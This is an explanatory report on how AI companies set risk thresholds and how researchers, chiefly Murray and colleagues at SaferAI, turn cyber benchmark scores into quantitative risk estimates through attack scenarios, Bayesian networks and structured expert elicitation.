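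Companies scored somewhat better on KRI thresholds when these could be qualitative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing levels of capability that trigger different responses. For quantitative thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. One threshold that does include numbers is OpenAI's for AI that improves itself. A model would cross it by helping to produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This is specific enough to measure, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much harm would follow.

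Some companies had removed numbers from their frameworks by the time of the grading. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from its final framework in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders can't tell whether it does if it gives none. Still, Koessler and colleagues hoped that having companies commit in advance would prevent them from removing a threshold after a model had passed it.

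The criteria came from SaferAI's own framework, so a company that had considered numerical tolerances and rejected them as premature would lose marks just like one that had never considered them. The graders disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Other graders have ranked companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other graders also count research and model documentation.

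The percentages are therefore weak measures of safety. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and suggest that flexible wording may suit a company still learning how to manage these risks. But their finding that no company stated a maximum probability doesn't depend on how they weighted the criteria, and readers can check it in the frameworks.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' cyber thresholds and similarly found that they generally lacked explicit probabilities. The thresholds work as yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below one counts as safe and a model just above it as dangerous. Many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "material". Companies often don't make clear whether they are judging the model alone or the model used by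 an expert, which can change the result greatly. They also concentrate on novel and spectacular attacks, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended network, and may miss a gradual rise in ordinary crime. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, a way of combining uncertain evidence, to improve the thresholds, so they too assess the frameworks as advocates of quantification.

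A few companies have published numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw or break critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this figure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish. These three figures measure what a model can do, while xAI's figure, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, measures severity. To turn any of them into a tolerance, a company would still need to state a probability.

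### Measuring risk against competitors

Several companies judged their models partly by comparison with other models. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework let it justify a release by how little risk the model added relative to competitors. Anthropic's older policy let it consider weaker safeguards if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model without adequate protection. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

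Such clauses exist because holding back a new model prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equally capable one from another company. But if five companies release models in turn, and each accepts one percentage point more risk than the most dangerous model already available, the risk rises by five points without any company exceeding its limit. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Koessler and colleagues had earlier described a worse case, in which companies also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, and each behaves recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. They consider added risk the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but say that the baseline needs a clear definition. A baseline without any AI would prevent the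 upward drift, but it would also make each company responsible for abilities that criminals could easily get elsewhere.

### The newer frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for acceptance criteria from developers. The framework defines the risks it covers to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels".

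This definition would become a tolerance if OpenAI set a maximum yearly probability for the 50 deaths or the $1 billion, but its rules for accepting risk contain no such figure. OpenAI refers instead to capability tiers, safety margins and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The top cyber tier repeats, almost word for word, the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's existing safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*.

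Anthropic has moved further from a fixed limit. In its earlier policy, the company promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the version that took effect in July 2026, it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It now recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. For basic chemical and biological weapons, for instance, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly".

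It does set numerical capability thresholds. One is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. Another is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic is right that one company's tolerance can't limit the risk from a whole industry, which is a good reason for regulators to set one for the industry. In the meantime, the company plans to explain in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It would be judging models it has already built and wants to sell, so the credibility of that judgment will depend largely on how freely the outside reviewers can disagree.

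## How does a benchmark score enter a risk model?

A company or regulator that has chosen a tolerance still needs a risk estimate to compare with it. Murray and colleagues produce one from benchmark scores in six steps. They choose attack scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the damage without AI, select benchmarks, estimate how a given score would change each part, and combine the parts into a total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents this as one of the field's two main approaches. Jackson and colleagues advocate the other, in which analysts use Bayesian networks to set thresholds. The approaches overlap because Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network in their last step.

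### Choosing the attacks

Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the way the attack works. For actors, Murray and colleagues use a RAND scale of "operational capacity" that runs from OC1 to OC5. Their nine cyber scenarios cover all five levels:

| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
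| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing logins to sell |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank's website with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | A leading state-level group, such as Russia's Sandworm | Sabotage of a regional electricity company; sabotage of a much larger one |
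| OC5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

The two ransomware scenarios form a pair, as do the two sabotage scenarios. Murray and colleagues can compare the scenarios within each pair to look for signs that AI helps the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets. They measure all harm in dollars, although an attack on a power grid could also kill people.

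Standard lists of actors, targets and vectors give 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were common in the past, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded military networks. They also dropped attacks for which they expected little help from AI. Dropping those attacks makes sense if the aim is to find danger, but the average uplift across the nine remaining scenarios probably overstates the average across all cybercrime as a result.

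The preference for familiar attacks has the opposite effect, since it could exclude new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. Murray and colleagues justify the preference by saying they were looking only twelve months ahead. They published in December 2025, so that period is almost over.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Each scenario has four risk factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success and damage per success. Actors and attempts are separate factors because AI might attract new criminals, speed up existing ones, or both. The probability of success is modeled in the most detail because it depends on many different skills.

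Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods sorted into 14 "tactics". A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as initial access (getting into the network), privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) or lateral movement (spreading to other computers). A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

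For ransomware against small firms, eleven tactics remain. Persistence, which means keeping long-term access, is left out because gangs now often finish within a day. Defence evasion is left out because an attacker who gets caught already counts as failing at some other step. Two of the eleven, reconnaissance and preparing the tools, have their success rate set at 100% because a gang that fails at either never launches an attack, so the failure is counted as a lower number of attempts.

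Murray and colleagues chose not to go further and trace every path through a typical company's network, because no single network represents thousands of firms and there is little data at that level of detail. Smaller steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark. But each time the modellers split a step, they may leave out a route that an expert judging the whole step would have considered. Experts may also picture different routes, in which case their combined answers describe no real attack.

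Where they do split a tactic into separate techniques, they combine the techniques with one of three "gates". If two techniques succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the gates work as follows:

- AND, where the attacker needs both: *p*₁ × *p*₂
- OR, where the attacker can try both and needs only one: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)
- CHOICE, where the attacker can try only one: *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂, where *w* is the chance of choosing the first

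Murray and colleagues describe CHOICE only in words, and the weighted average is the simplest formula for it. CHOICE applies, for example, to a spy who can smuggle data out either through hidden network traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but can't risk exposure by trying both.

Suppose that tricking an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 40% of the time. An attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time. One who can try only one, chosen at random, succeeds 35% of the time, and one who needs both to work succeeds 12% of the time. Choosing the wrong gate could therefore distort the result more than a fairly large error in either probability.

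The OR formula assumes that the two techniques succeed or fail independently. It also leaves out any route that nobody thought of. Modellers often add a "leak" term, a small probability that an attack succeeds by an unlisted route. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which tends to make attacks look harder than they are.

The steps of the whole attack combine like an AND gate, except that each probability depends on what has happened so far:

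P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) is the chance of succeeding at the second step given success at the first. The condition matters because an intruder who has already got into a firm has probably found one with weak security, so the next step is likely to be easier than at an average firm. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct when the steps are related in this way, provided the experts keep the condition in mind when they answer.

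### Estimating the damage without AI

The scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms gives an example of a real baseline. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They estimate that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people and that 80 of the gangs target firms of that size. Of those, 32 both steal and encrypt files, and about 10 break in through software flaws.

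They put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year. Staff time suggested a limit of about 150, while records of past successes pointed to 350, and the need for a steady income to 400. The probability of success is 6.4%. It is the product of nine uncertain steps, from 50% for running malicious code on the victim's computers to 90% for collecting the files. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

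10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these numbers has a wide range. The number of gangs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40, which by itself would put the baseline anywhere from about $10 million to $400 million. An error in the number of gangs largely cancels out when someone estimates how many times AI multiplies the damage, but not when they compare the total with a tolerance in dollars.

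Murray and colleagues checked whether the result was plausible. It implies an income of roughly $150,000 a year for each gang member and, scaled up to all affiliates, about $600 million in ransoms, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. These checks could reveal a baseline that was ten times too high, but probably not one that was double what it should be.

Murray and colleagues also tested the expert review of this scenario. They falsified three of its twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who disagreed with all three. They had lowered the chance of collecting the files from 90% to 25%, but the expert did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle. They had also raised the chance of privilege escalation from 70% to 90%, and the expert found those estimates only "a little high". The expert knew that some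 values might be false, and a reviewer without that warning might well have missed a 20-point error.

### Choosing a benchmark

The next step is to find a measurement that can serve as a KRI. Candidates include red-team exercises, incident reports and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and apply only to the AI model tested. Reports of incidents involving AI are still too scarce to use. Benchmarks are cheap, and evaluators can rerun them on each new model.

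A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the attack, and researchers must accept it as a sound measure. It must also leave room for scores to rise, because once models solve nearly every task (saturation), the benchmark can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Three more conditions make the estimation simpler. The scoring can't rely on another AI model as a judge, because changing the judge would make old and new scores incomparable. The benchmark should have a modest number of realistic tasks instead of hundreds of small questions, and those tasks must be rankable by difficulty.

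Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others for consisting of multiple-choice questions or using a language model as the grader. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles described earlier. BountyBench uses real software flaws from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. In late 2025 the best published result on BountyBench was 12.5%.

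These conditions favour benchmarks that are easy to work with, sometimes over more relevant ones. Neither of the selected benchmarks tests social engineering (deceiving people), although the OC1 scenario depends on it. Murray and colleagues list this gap as a limitation. The benchmarks they rejected include CyberSecEval 3, which covers automated social engineering according to Jackson and colleagues. For a phishing scenario, a test of deception might be a better indicator than a test of cryptography, even if the deception test is scored less accurately.

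### From a percentage to a task

A score such as 55% doesn't specify which tasks a model can solve, and experts would find it hard to picture how such a model could help a criminal. Murray and colleagues therefore convert the score into the hardest task that the model can solve reliably (more than nine times out of ten). They assume that the model can also solve every easier task and will usually fail at harder ones.

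The ranking of Cybench tasks comes from First Solve Time, the time the fastest human team needed for each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways: by scoring their difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. Murray and colleagues merged the four rankings by giving each task points for its position in each one, then had a cybersecurity expert check part of the result.

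To convert the Cybench score, Murray and colleagues started with Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved. They counted as failures the five tasks that Anthropic had not run, which gave 20 out of 42, and assumed that the solved tasks were the 20 easiest. They had estimates for only ten of the 42 tasks, so they rounded down to the nearest of those, Labyrinth Linguist, which ranks 19th and took the fastest team 43 minutes.

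The human experts gave estimates for only five Cybench tasks. Of these, the nearest one below the model's level was Primary Knowledge, which ranks 11th and took 11 minutes. Rounding down to that task treats a model that solved about 20 tasks as if it could solve only 11, so it probably understates the risk.

The conversion for BountyBench is harder to defend. The best AI agent found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a list of 47 ordered from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they took the agent's level to be task 14. But the agent solved only two of the first 14 tasks, and its other three successes were at task 29 or above. It also had three tries at each task.

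Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that AI models don't solve tasks in a neat order of difficulty. "The hardest task it can reliably solve" therefore describes an agent's ability only roughly.

### Linking the task to the risk factors

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. Each quantity has a rule for how likely its values are, given the values of the quantities that point to it. Once someone fixes the value of one quantity, a computer can work out how likely the values of the others are.

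In the cyber models, each of the two benchmarks has an indicator node whose state is the hardest task solved. Each risk factor that AI might change has an arrow from one of these nodes and a separate probability distribution for each of that node's states. For a step in the attack, the distribution is over P(*sᵢ* | *sᵢ*₋₁, *B*), the chance of success given success at the previous step and benchmark state *B*. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, provide the distributions.

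An analyst who isn't sure what an AI model can do may also spread probability over several states of the indicator node, for example 60% on one task and 40% on the next. The same approach works if some criminals use a better AI model than others.

Murray and colleagues link ten risk factors for ransomware attacks on small firms to benchmarks. They link initial access, execution and privilege escalation to BountyBench because its tasks involve similar work. They link lateral movement and file encryption to Cybench, which has a few tasks with several servers and many on cryptography. Steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, such as collecting the files, keep their baseline values because AI can't improve them much.

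The number of gangs and the number of attempts have no obvious benchmark. Murray and colleagues link both to BountyBench, because more criminals will attempt an attack if its early steps become easier. They link damage to Cybench, because better encryption makes it harder for victims to recover their files. They concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. Every part of the total formally depends on benchmark scores, but some of those links are much weaker than others. For example, experts have to forecast criminal behavior to estimate how many more gangs a higher-scoring model would attract.

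Each factor depends on only one benchmark. Linking a factor to both benchmarks, with five tasks from each, would require estimates for 25 pairs of tasks instead of five tasks.

An invented example with three attack steps shows how the factors combine. It compares a world without AI with one in which criminals use a model that has reached a certain Cybench task:

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI |
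|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then gaining administrator rights | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |

Without AI, 10% of 1,000 attempts succeed (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), which gives 100 successes and $100 million of damage a year. With AI, 15% of 1,440 attempts succeed, which gives 216 successes and about $238 million of damage. The uplift is about $138 million a year.

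If AI affected only the three attack steps, and not the number of gangs or how often they attack, 1,000 attempts at a 15% success rate would give 150 successful attacks, about 70% of the 216 with AI's full effect. The other 30% or so comes from the extra gangs and attempts, which have some of the weakest links to a benchmark.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The table uses one number for each factor, but an expert who answers "0.5" might also consider 0.3 or 0.7 plausible. Murray and colleagues therefore turn each answer into a curve that peaks at the expert's best guess and is wider when the expert is less certain.

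The risk model uses the beta distribution for probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and the height of the curve at probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1). If both are 5, the curve peaks at 0.5 and has about 90% of its area between 0.25 and 0.75. Raising both equally makes the curve narrower.

The number of gangs and the damage per attack can exceed 1, so the risk model uses a PERT distribution for each. This is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. With a most likely value of *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If the most likely number of gangs is 120, the minimum 60 and the maximum 240, the mean is 130. The mean is above the most likely value because the maximum is further from that value than the minimum is, so multiplying most likely values together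 can understate expected damage.

No simple formula gives the distribution of the total, so modelers use Monte Carlo sampling. For each draw, a computer picks one expert at random, takes a random value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Using one expert per draw keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. One draw might be 110 gangs, 14 attempts, chances of 0.45, 0.62 and 0.5, and $0.9 million per success, for a total of about $193 million. Another might come to $445 million. After many thousands of draws (100,000 for some of the published estimates), the share of totals above any given amount is the estimated probability that expected damage exceeds that amount.

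The spread of these totals reflects doubt about the average year. It doesn't include the luck that makes one year worse than another.

### Comparing the result with a tolerance

Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most $500 million a year to expected ransomware damage. The invented scenario covers only one kind of ransomware attack, so Murray and colleagues would first estimate its share of the total. If that share is a fifth, the scenario's allowance is $100 million. Its uplift is $138 million, so safeguards must remove about 27% of it. The developer then checks whether its KCIs support that figure.

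The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the scenario represents a fifth of ransomware. If it represents only a tenth, the allowance falls to $50 million and safeguards must remove about 64% of the uplift. Past crime figures are an uncertain guide to this share, because AI may add more to some kinds of attack than to others. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios don't add up to a total risk.

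A cautious regulator might also look beyond the average. If one draw in ten puts the uplift above $250 million, a regulator who wants 90% confidence would require safeguards that remove 60% of the uplift.

Checking a tolerance such as "at most a 1% added chance per year of an attack costing more than $500 million" also requires the share of successful attacks that cost that much. If that share were one in 10,000, the 216 successes with AI would mean a yearly chance of about 2.1%, compared with 1% for the 100 successes without AI. The added risk would be about 1.1 percentage points, slightly over the limit. But in this method experts estimate average damage, not the rare extremes, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately.

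## How do human experts turn a solved task into a probability?

Murray and colleagues ask cybersecurity experts for estimates because nobody has data on how much more often ransomware attacks succeed when the criminals have an AI model that can solve a particular hacking puzzle. Given the hardest task a model can solve, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to succeed at a particular step of an attack. They repeat this for a series of harder tasks, which gives a probability for each level of benchmark performance.

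Experts turn a solved task into a probability through a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments when data are lacking. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. For AI, the experts must also read a description of one puzzle and imagine what else a model that solved it could do.

### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a kind of Delphi study. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first looks into the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts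 don't have to agree. Afterward, each expert gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically, usually by averaging them.

An example from the Great Barrier Reef shows why the discussion matters. Experts predicted the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count in a two-minute tow at one reef. All but one expected 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The surveyors' actual average was 0.14.

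To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Experts are also less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. The analyst then rescales the ranges to the same confidence level so that the group can compare them. For example, an expert might put an attack's success rate between 20% and 50%, with a best guess of 30%, and be 60% confident in that range. Multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60 gives a range of about 17% to 57% at 80% confidence.

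The protocol has done well where researchers could check the answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about the reef and learned nearly all the true values within months. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has also helped people predict which research findings will replicate.

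### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the protocol on a single step of one attack. In this step, a criminal group that has used tailored phishing emails to get into a large US company must create malware and get it running there. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts were told to assume that the phishing had worked and that the criminals had full use of the AI model, so their answers don't account for any protection from safeguards.

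The two-hour workshop took place online. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The organisers split the experts into two groups and separated people from the same organisation.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven estimates for each of the first two tasks and five for each of the three harder ones. The table shows the average of each group's final estimates, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

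| Hardest task the AI model can solve | First Solve Time (fastest human team) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun: find hidden text in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools: exploit a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable: get past a filter on Python commands | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail: escape from a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
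| Frog WAF: get past a web firewall and run commands on the server | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. In government tests, models such as OpenAI's o1 had reliably solved most tasks with a First Solve Time of up to 32 minutes and few with longer times. This places them between the first two rows. For a model that saturates Cybench, the estimate was 40% to 65%.

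That last range is for an average, so it doesn't have to contain any expert's answer. For Frog WAF, both experts in Group B settled on 38%, while the three in Group A settled on 70%, 70% and 75%. Nobody's final answer was between 40% and 65%, though a reader could easily mistake the range for a spread of opinion around 50%.

This difference affects how much safeguards must reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that this kind of attack causes $100 million of damage a year without AI, and a regulator will accept another $50 million. If AI changes only the malware step, Group B's 38% implies an extra $52 million of damage, and safeguards must remove about 4% of that increase. Group A's 72% implies an extra $188 million, of which safeguards must remove about 73%.

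### Hard puzzles and messy operations

The experts in Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would provide much of the skill they lack. They also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware development. One expert gave 60% for Pickle Jail because the task demanded extensive work with code under realistic constraints. Another, who gave 75% for Frog WAF, had seen fairly capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid web firewalls.

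Group B thought the puzzles revealed little about real operations, because a competition task is an isolated problem, while developing malware involves many connected problems at once. They also thought that few people know how to build an effective system around a language model. One expert could not have solved Pickle Jail in four hours, but still settled on a probability of 33% because building such tools is hard.

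The two groups disagreed about what holds criminals back, though both could agree that Frog WAF is difficult. A model that solves Frog WAF removes the main obstacle if criminals mainly lack technical skill, but it helps much less if their main difficulty is fitting many pieces together inside an unfamiliar network. Some in Group A saw this limitation too. One noted that Network Tools uses a "toy" program built for a competition and that solving it would not help malware evade detection, but still gave a probability of 45%.

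It is hard to tell how much of the split came from the experts' own views and how much from their conversations. One expert in Group B wrote that the discussion had led them to give more weight to whether a task resembled a real network and less to how hard it was. In Group A, one expert raised an estimate for Pickle Jail from 40% to 55% after colleagues had given 55% and 60%. By the end, the five experts probably gave closer to two independent opinions than five.

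Murray and colleagues recommend running uplift studies and investigating why experts disagree about what a test measures. They conclude that more hacking competitions won't settle the disagreement. But uplift studies can only test existing models, and they point out that nobody could run a realistic one on elite state hackers stealing military secrets. For future models, and for attacks like that, someone still has to judge what a benchmark score implies.

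### Ambiguous questions and rising estimates

The pilot's question was vague in several ways. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how well the criminals could use AI and how much time the criminals had. It was also unclear whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. One expert in Group B gave 75% for the easiest task and cut this to 30% after the discussion, which suggests a misunderstanding. More careful drafting helps but may not be enough. In the reef study, the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the questions, but two of the 14 were still ambiguous.

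In their later method, Murray and colleagues use the stricter definition described earlier, in which the model reliably solves the hardest task and every easier one. They encourage experts to consider the broader abilities this implies, not just the skills needed for the task.

In the pilot, Unbreakable took the fastest human team about three times as long as Network Tools, yet two of the three remaining experts in Group A gave it a lower estimate. One of them considered it more tedious than creative and noted that much had already been written about such tricks. Under the new definition, a lower estimate makes no sense, because a model that can solve Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools. But the expert may have been right that the skill Unbreakable tests is less useful to criminals. If so, First Solve Time is a poor measure of danger, and the new definition hides that problem.

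The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates. The experts worked from the easiest task to the hardest, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Estimates should rise with a model's ability anyway, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from the order. Giving different experts different task orders would help separate the two effects.

The 25% baseline may also have acted as an anchor. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until after the first round, because experts tend to stay close to any number they see. In the pilot, everyone saw the baseline at the start, and many of Group B's answers were within five points of it. But the organisers could hardly have left it out, because experts need a baseline to estimate an improvement.

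### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

For the models published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues ran a longer study of ransomware attacks on small firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, and gave a best guess, a range, a confidence level and reasons for each. The experts worked in their own time, met online to discuss the results, and then gave a second round of estimates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, led the discussion.

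The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability that starts at 70% can't grow by a factor of more than about 1.4, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

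The experts also disagreed about how criminals behave, which a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the main barrier to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a major ransomware supplier, had asked criminals who wanted to use its software for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware, although a gang without a known name may struggle to make a credible threat. The experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. AI could automate the slowest technical work, but gangs might not want the extra attention that more attacks would bring.

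The experts' probability estimates depended heavily on how closely a task resembled the step in the attack. They thought that a model limited to the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help anyone get into a network. The later tasks involve exploiting flaws that could themselves let an intruder in, so a model that solved them might bring the chance of success close to 100%. But many experts found it hard to infer anything from a benchmark about whether a victim would pay. They noted that recent training methods can produce models that are very strong at science and code without being much better at writing, so a model that is good at hacking may not be good at negotiating.

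Some estimates looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks linked to one risk factor. In a small panel, a single odd answer can move the average noticeably. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 20 people, although they say that groups gain little beyond 6 to 12. A panel of nine is therefore reasonable, but the five who gave usable answers to the pilot's harder tasks were too few. Hemming and colleagues also warn that experience and reputation are poor predictors of who will estimate well.

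### Do experts know when to be uncertain?

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the width of each range and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved further from the average, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

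An expert who disagrees with eight informed colleagues has reason to be less certain, so a high score is a good sign. The expert who scored 0.08 was almost as certain when far from the group as when close to it. This could be overconfidence, but the expert may also have known something the others didn't.

The correlation doesn't show who was right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts could be far from the true value. It also doesn't show whether the ranges were wide enough. If an expert made every range ten times narrower, the rankings and the correlation would stay the same. The group average is also an unreliable reference point, because one extreme answer can pull it away from the other answers, as happened with the starfish. And both the ranges and the disagreements are larger for damage in dollars than for probabilities, so pooling the two without adjusting for units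 would by itself produce some correlation.

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues could test the 80% ranges by counting how many contained the true value, but Murray and colleagues had no true values to check against.

### The cost of asking people

Elicitation on this scale is slow. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions a day when experts meet in person, so two rounds of 50 would take at least five days. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to help. At that pace, the same panel could need nine months to complete nine risk models, and the AI models being assessed could be out of date by then. Murray and colleagues therefore used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios and language models for the other eight.

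## Can language models stand in for the experts?

Nine risk models, each with several risk factors and five levels of AI ability, need thousands of estimates. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about its cyber models, SaferAI says that asking human experts about a single scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later put the same ransomware questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

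For eight of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an LLM estimator, a large language model prompted to give estimates in place of a human expert. Nobody knows the true values, so researchers can check an estimator only indirectly, by giving it similar questions with known answers, seeing whether its answers are consistent, or comparing them with people's.

### How SaferAI's estimator works

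The estimator, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers each question five times, playing a different cybersecurity expert each time. One persona leads a red team that tests large companies' defences, and its profile emphasises stealth. Earlier work used 50 brief job descriptions from many fields, but Murray and colleagues chose five detailed profiles to save time and computing costs.

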